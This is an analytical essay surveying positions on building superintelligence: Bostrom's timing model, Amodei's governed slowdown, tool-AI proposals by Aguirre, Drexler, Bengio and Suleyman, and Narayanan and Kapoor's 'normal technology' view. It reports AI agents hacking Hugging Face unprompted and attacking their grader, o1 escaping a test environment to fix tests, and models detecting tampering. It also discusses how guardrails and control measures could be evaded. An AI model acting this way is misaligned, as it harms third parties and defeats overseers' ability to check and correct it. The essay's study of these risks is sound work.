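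The comparison with "never" also tells us little about whether to wait a few years, so Bostrom goes on to model the date of the launch. People die at a constant rate m₀ before it and at a much lower rate m₁ after a success, while safety research gradually reduces the risk P that the launch ends in catastrophe. If we count every year of life equally, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers P by more than roughly

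m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The first term is the share of people who would die while waiting but would have survived the launch. The second is a small allowance for the year of waiting that everyone else lives through.

In Bostrom's model, launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low. Higher risks justify waiting, but typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow progress gives little reason to wait. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, never launching is best. When life after the launch is no better than life now, valuing future years less makes the best delay longer.

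However, assuming a constant death rate can make short delays look more harmful than they are. The constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years of life is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but only about 0.75% of people die each year, because deaths are concentrated in old age. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, so that the first year of waiting lowers it by one point. At a death rate of 2.5%, waiting that year would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by about 2.2 points, so launching immediately would be best under the model. At 0.75%, a reduction of about 0.6 points would be enough, and the best delay would be about five years.

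Bostrom generally advises moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the paper sets aside the question of future people and that other factors matter too. His earlier work found that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the position in *Optimal Timing* accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent".

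### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei argues similarly that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use extra time to study those problems directly.

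Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

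More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. OpenAI supported the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but said only that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future". IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that American officials use their talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI development.

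Amodei's September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

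Anthropic has committed to the first step. The other two depend on rivals and governments. Amodei favors continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips during negotiations.

In November he also proposed a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement. A developer that finished a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen later.

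The length of the wait matters because new models now arrive so quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, roughly one to two months apart. A 14-day wait would be shorter than that gap, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would usually be longer, so Anthropic would often have trained a newer model before it could use the previous one for capability research.

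### The oversight this plan relies on

Six employees of METR began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what the company removed.

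An earlier METR investigation of Anthropic shows how much such removals can matter. Its November report concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement of the pace because it cannot check the evidence it most needs.

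Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who act with a regulator's authority, METR works at Anthropic's invitation and cannot stop a training run. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the access but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

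The plan also needs safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before each large training run as well as before release, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. But a company writing a safety case before training has to predict what the model will be able to do, and may predict badly. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments but doubts that they will restrain a company that only wants to meet the formal requirements.

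Amodei's other safeguard is the character that developers train into the model. Anthropic trains Claude, its family of models, on a published "constitution", a set of values and principles. Under the constitution, Claude should for now put human oversight ahead of its other values. It may disagree openly but should not resist when its legitimate overseers correct it or shut it down. Anthropic intends to give its models more independence as evidence grows that they can be trusted. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei also wants constant monitoring of models and laws that require companies to disclose what they find.

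The argument for having models accept correction is that training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. Accepting correction usually does little harm if the model's values are good, and could prevent a disaster if they are bad. This works only if the same training makes the model willing to accept correction even when it fails to give it good values. Someone also has to judge when a model has earned more trust, which becomes harder as models surpass their overseers. Developers hope that other AI systems can help with this.

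### Wang against a "handover"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, shares the aim of building superintelligence but thinks making it safe is not enough. His statement of 22 November 2026 came a day after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians are still checking the proof. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports Wang's argument that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it. Even if the proof is correct, that conclusion is uncertain, because AI research also requires choosing promising questions and running slow, expensive experiments. Wang himself counts experimentation among the remaining gaps.

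He accuses the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. He argues that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that developers should build technology that leaves everyone with more control over their own lives. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, or of unconstrained self-improvement. His position therefore rules out AI systems that do as people intend but make all the important decisions, an outcome that a purely technical idea of safety would permit.

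He does not propose stopping, and his practical suggestions are modest. TheWrap reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He also mentioned a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. That would limit the share of computing power used for self-improvement, but not the amount. If a company kept the share at 10% and doubled its total computing power, it would also double the amount it used for self-improvement.

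### What the companies have done

Plans for a governed pace depend on companies accepting delays that cost them money. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, quotes Amodei as later writing that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom meet its condition for pausing, especially when competition is intense.

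Anthropic had also changed an earlier commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that in 2025 Anthropic released a model under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

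Companies have nevertheless sometimes slowed down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause followed a serious failure, but Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay in November, which makes the delay better evidence for his approach. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

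A six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration METR found. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year with six weeks lost would still produce about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own policy.

The voluntary White House Accord does not require the companies that signed it to slow down. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

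The companies also have a commercial interest in how people see these measures. Anthropic went public in November 2026, the same month Amodei announced the delay. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and described it as protection against theft of the model. It also quotes critics who suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A legal waiting period could protect the current leaders from faster rivals, but it would also slow the leaders. These motives are a reason to prefer rules that outsiders can enforce, which Amodei also requests.

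It is unclear what Anthropic would do if its rivals agreed to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause if several leading developers in several countries joined it on the same terms. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a conditional ban is mainly about whether governments can enforce one. Otherwise, they also disagree about how much harm a delay would do and how safely anyone can build superintelligence now.

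## The case for superhuman tools without a superhuman general agent

Supporters of a ban and supporters of a governed pace mostly disagree about when anyone should build superintelligence. A third group thinks people can get most of its benefits without building it. They welcome programs that outperform every expert at a limited task, but object to a single system that can do almost any intellectual work and act on its own.

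Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sets out this position clearly in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing them well). A system with only one or two of these can remain a tool. A self-driving car is autonomous and intelligent, but it can only drive. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was intelligent and general but did little until a user typed a question.

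Aguirre thinks that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI and that people can probably manage them. *Keep the Future Human* opposes building the full combination until developers can guarantee that it is secure, which is close to what the petition demands. The essay adds a plan for what to build in the meantime and proposes limits on computing power, stricter liability and safety standards.

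One weakness is that developers can easily make a system more autonomous. Making a model more intelligent usually takes an expensive training run, but making it more autonomous may take only a short program that feeds its answers back into it and lets it use a computer. A model can therefore gain autonomy after its training has ended, and a limit on training would not cover that change.

### A superhuman tool that laboratories can test

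AlphaFold is the kind of tool this group wants more of. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids, which helps biologists work out what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Laboratories can check a prediction by finding the structure another way, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. A biologist can therefore discover that AlphaFold is wrong without understanding how it reached its answer.

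These experiments are slow, so researchers can test only a small share of the predictions. They can still learn a lot about the rest from a random sample, because AlphaFold, unlike an agent that can recognise a test, has no aims that would lead it to make its mistakes in the predictions they don't test.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) draws on his research at Google DeepMind and describes AI as the newest instrument scientists use to extend their perception. Even a narrow instrument can be dangerous, however, because a program that is superhuman at designing medicines might also be superhuman at designing poisons.

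### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how developers actually produce AI and rejects the usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational mind with goals. AI research yields systems that perform tasks, which he calls services. As researchers automate more tasks, including those involved in AI research, these services could eventually cover everything people want done, a result he calls "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk that Effective Altruism published as *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI, since the collection of services is general even though no single service has to be.

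A drug company, for example, could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and another to plan the manufacturing. Each would have a fixed task and budget, and would stop when it delivered its result. The company's staff would decide what to request and what to do with the results. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product, so the staff could also order an agent for a particular job.

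This arrangement keeps people in charge only while they coordinate the services themselves, but companies would pay to automate that coordination too. Some customers would want an agent anyway. An investor, for example, might like to tell a system to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone, which no collection of bounded services offers.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the neural-network pioneer who signed the petition, wants AI that is intelligent and general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

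Developers train language models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues think the first step can teach a model human drives, such as self-preservation, and the second can teach it to please or deceive. They would train the Scientist AI to treat text as evidence. If an article claims that a drug works, the training data would record only that the author made the claim. The system would separately estimate whether the drug works, and might conclude that the author's funding explains the claim better than the drug's effectiveness does. Its developers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer.

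The training method would also favour short theories. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory would halve its initial probability, so a theory with ten bits of hidden goals would start out 1,024 times less likely. This may offer less protection than the figure suggests, because a system that predicts people already has to represent their goals and might need few extra bits to adopt one. Bengio and colleagues agree that this threat needs more research.

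Even a system with no goals can affect what it predicts. Suppose a regulator asks one whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the answer. A forecast of 95% might start a run that destroys the bank, while a forecast of 1% might calm depositors and save it. Either forecast could prove accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. The regulator could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that answer is less useful to a regulator who plans to publish it.

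### How probabilities can guide or block an action

A system that only assigns probabilities can help scientists choose experiments. The best experiment is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about which theory is right:

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. In the first experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. Whatever the result, one theory's probability will rise to 90%, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the experiment provides 0.53 bits of information. In a second experiment, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the result provides only 0.03 bits. The scientists would run the first experiment and add the result to the data. Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate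 program to propose informative ones.

The same probabilities can be used to block another AI's actions. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause a harm people have specified. Ordinary code then blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit people have set. Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the system would estimate the chance that the action breaks a rule on at least one plausible reading.

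Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this rule more precise for the system's own answers. Let p₁ be the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, and p₀ the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where α is the limit. A rise in the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 scores 2.3, while a rise from 10% to 11% scores only 0.11. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds about eleven times as much risk in absolute terms. People who use this rule where the danger is already high would need an absolute limit too.

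Small risks can also accumulate. Fifty answers that each score 0.1 would all pass, but if their effects add up, they would multiply the odds of harm by e^5, or about 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers must check the whole series of answers as well as each one. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false when a doctor needs to know a drug dose in an emergency.

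People would therefore keep the power to define harm and decide how much risk to accept, but they would have to trust the estimates. Bengio wants the guardrail to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A superhuman agent would then need a superhuman guardrail, and overseers could rarely tell for themselves whether its estimates were right, so the design depends on the guardrail being honest.

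### What Bengio's group has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. TRT World reported that it had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, and that its backers included the Future of Life Institute. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

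LawZero's main result so far is the formal safety argument it published in July 2026. It says that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

All the predictors that could exist before training can be grouped by how closely they match the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because the training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. However, nobody can calculate R or C directly.

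They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a single blind spot for slow emotional manipulation could cause all of these errors, and if one predictor in 1,000 had it, R would be about one in 1,000. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, although a search that found none would not prove it.

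The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues also set requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but they do not supply a finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a stricter guardrail would still withhold more answers that would have been useful.

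In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released system. One paper reports that existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, which is a safety concern because a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

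Bengio does not expect rivals to wait for him unless they are pressured to. He wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, CBS News reports in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses "superintelligence" to mean something closer to a set of specialised tools. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) calls for "domain-specific superintelligence" that stays subordinate to humanity forever and delivers practical benefits to billions of people. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

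Suleyman plans to keep people in charge by limiting each system's field and building it only if people can control it. But a field such as medicine is broad. A system that designs and runs clinical trials would need to understand biology, statistics, law and how patients behave, so it might end up nearly as general as the systems he wants to avoid. His commitment to control will also be hardest to keep when a competitor is ahead. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Microsoft's new team as a sign that the company intended to catch up in the race to build AGI.

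### Whether tools can compete with agents

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents because agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. Solving a hard problem requires deciding which data to collect, what to calculate next and when to stop. An agent can get better at these decisions by learning from their results, while a tool leaves many of them to people, who are slower and may choose badly.

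Waiting for human approval can also make an agent much slower. An agent that takes 1,000 steps of one second each finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the job takes almost 17 hours. A company whose rival skips the approvals will be under pressure to skip them as well.

Some evidence supports Gwern's view. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that developers now reward models for taking a series of actions that solves a problem. The best score on a test of real software-engineering tasks rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, although OpenAI later found that leading models had seen some of the test problems in training. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference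 workshop, which shows that an agent can do publishable research but not that it does better than a scientist with a good tool.

Defenders of tools can reply that much of an agent's intelligence still comes from prediction from existing data. An agent may be a large predictive model with fairly little additional training and software, in which case scientists could use the predictor directly. Supervision can also be selective. If a guardrail refers only 1% of the 1,000 steps to a person, the job takes about 27 minutes instead of 17 hours. But the person then depends on the guardrail to pick the right steps, and may stop paying attention if nearly all the steps it refers are harmless.

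These replies show that tools could be good enough for many purposes, especially research, but not that they would outcompete agents in an open market. This position therefore probably needs rules that make the most dangerous agents illegal or very expensive to operate. Strict liability for harm done by systems that combine all three of Aguirre's properties would be one such rule.

Another objection is that recent advances came from general models, not specialised ones like AlphaFold. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics, which another OpenAI model then proved. Many of the mathematical results of 2026 also came from general models. This is a serious problem for Suleyman, whose plan favours specialised systems, but less so for Bengio, because the Scientist AI would be general and because physicists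 worked with OpenAI on the new formula. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general system to train narrow ones that know only about the relevant science, but somebody would first have to build the general system and keep it secure.

### Turning an answerer into an agent

A user can turn an AI that answers questions well into an agent without retraining it. The user asks which action is most likely to achieve a goal, takes that action, adds the result to the next question and asks again. A short program can automate these steps and keep the record, so the AI doesn't need to remember anything between questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could do this with the Scientist AI, perhaps for military or commercial reasons.

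A tool that only answers questions might recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources its owner controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan might be to let it act. The tool could give this answer without any wish for independence, just by being right about which plan works best.

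*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers can't keep their systems docile just by intending to, because training that makes AI more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio largely agrees about current training methods, so he proposes different ones. His proposal doesn't help with agents that people build deliberately.

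*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that promoting tools while restricting agents could be a mistake. If tools become excellent planners before anyone builds strong agents, the first strong agents will have excellent plans available immediately. It might then be safer to develop agents early, while they are weak enough for people to survive their failures. This argument assumes that somebody will build agents anyway. It is also somewhat weaker now, because companies already turn each new generation of models into agents.

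Developers can make the conversion harder by keeping the model on their own servers, recording how customers use it and applying the guardrail to every answer. These measures fail if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. They also don't stop the developer from making the conversion.

An answerer can give its owner an agent's power even if nobody automates it. A government could ask which officials are likely to resist a coup, what would persuade each of them to cooperate and in what order to approach them, then have its staff carry out the plan. People would remain in control, but only the people allowed to ask the questions. Aguirre accepts that concentration of power is a real concern even with tools. A guardrail would protect the public from such uses only if someone other than the owner decided which harms it had to block.

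## The case that superior reasoning is not the main danger

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the worry should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Supporters of a ban, of a governed pace and of tools all worry instead about what will happen once AI reasons better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes, without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs.

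A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have major effects. In an interview by Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan compares AI with electricity and the industrial revolutions, and expects it to transform the world over decades.

### Keeping capability apart from power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of superintelligence into two claims, that growing capability gives AI more power and that growing power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep more capable AI from gaining power, so they work on alignment instead. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and want to limit AI's power by restricting what AI systems can access and do.

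They also deny that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could surpass people. A July 2026 reply to Andrea Miotti's treaty proposal, published in Persuasion, goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. But a system that was mediocre at everything except hacking could still do great damage. The case depends much more on the claim about power than on the claim about intelligence.

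The reply to Miotti also rejects the idea of runaway self-improvement, arguing that almost every real process eventually stops improving. That may be true, but AI could stop improving at a level well above human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that many obstacles lie outside the AI system. An AI that redesigned itself to invent better drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials.

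### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They make this comparison because people have always increased their abilities with tools. They make an exception for chess, where a player with an engine can hardly do better than copy its moves. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, because fast calculation seldom matters as much elsewhere.

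This standard is flawed as a test of oversight, because someone who merely passes on an AI's answers also counts as a person using AI, and will always do as well as the AI alone. Suppose a system answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly with or without a human supervisor. The supervisor has either changed nothing or spoiled as many answers as she corrected. To find out whether she is useful, we would have to compare the pair with the AI alone.

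### Slow adoption

New technology changes society only after people reorganise their work around it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in a September 2025 guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

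Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

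The usage figures predate the models of 2026, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. A more serious problem is that slow adoption limits the harm from widespread use, but a dangerous agent can do harm even if only one developer runs it. The guide attributes AI's risks to deployment rather than development, yet the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

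### Control without out-thinking the system

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action an AI takes. They expect the reviewer to approve actions without properly checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use to control complicated machines and software.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Under the security principle of "least privilege", the agent gets only the access its task requires, so it can pay only approved suppliers. A circuit breaker stops all payments once they reach $10,000 in a day, and auditors check the accounts every week. However clever the agent is, it can misdirect at most $70,000 between audits, and the auditors do not need to follow its reasoning.

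That limit is reliable only while the agent cannot get it raised. A system good at hacking might raise it directly, and a persuasive one might talk the finance director into raising it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the second possibility when they call control easier "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Some harms are also hard to cap in advance, such as the damage from a subtly flawed drug design.

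Institutions also have to be willing to use these methods. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a competitor with a better safety record. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, and against extraordinary restrictions. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

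### The companies behind the systems

A related complaint is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the companies that build and run AI. An opinion article in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, argues that describing an AI system as having "gone rogue" presents a failure of design or supervision as a machine acting alone, even though people chose the system's permissions and decided to run it. The article also warns that companies promising extraordinary capabilities can make themselves indispensable advisers on their own regulation.

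This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what their agents do. It is a weaker reason to set aside the question of superior reasoning, because a company is more likely to give an agent dangerous permissions if it cannot predict what the agent will do with them. The article's remedies include independent testing, incident reporting and penalties for preventable failures, which many people who fear superintelligence also want.

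### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor tied their general view to predictions about two tasks, forecasting and persuasion, at which they thought people already perform about as well as anyone can. They predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought this would hold particularly for "teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

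Both predictions allow AI to equal trained people, and neither says how large a lead would be meaningful.

### Persuasion

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have since run the most thorough test of AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

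All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
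|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters uses only AI conversations from the same experiment, so it is not exactly comparable with the others.)

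The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

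The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner said something false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

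These results refute the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversations with strangers. They do not test the exact prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and giving a few pence to charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point before the study appeared, noting that people often donate voluntarily when they discussed an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus.

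The exception for self-interest offers little reassurance about oversight, though, because an auditor can believe an AI's false claim that a system is safe, and sign a form, without sacrificing anything.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This suggests that lasting mass persuasion is harder, but brief persuasion could still affect a decision to release a model, because the auditor has to agree for only a day.

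The experiment with the slower AI gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The AI seems to have won by supplying more information rather than by reasoning better, and a limit on length and speed removed its advantage. An organisation could impose the same limit on an AI that reports to its auditors, but the AI would lose some of the speed that made it useful.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI had little room to beat good forecasters because much of the future is unpredictable. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

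q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

where lower is better. The first term is error that nobody can avoid. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. Nobody knows the true probability, and better information can make an event more predictable, but when forecasters are already good, the differences between them are small.

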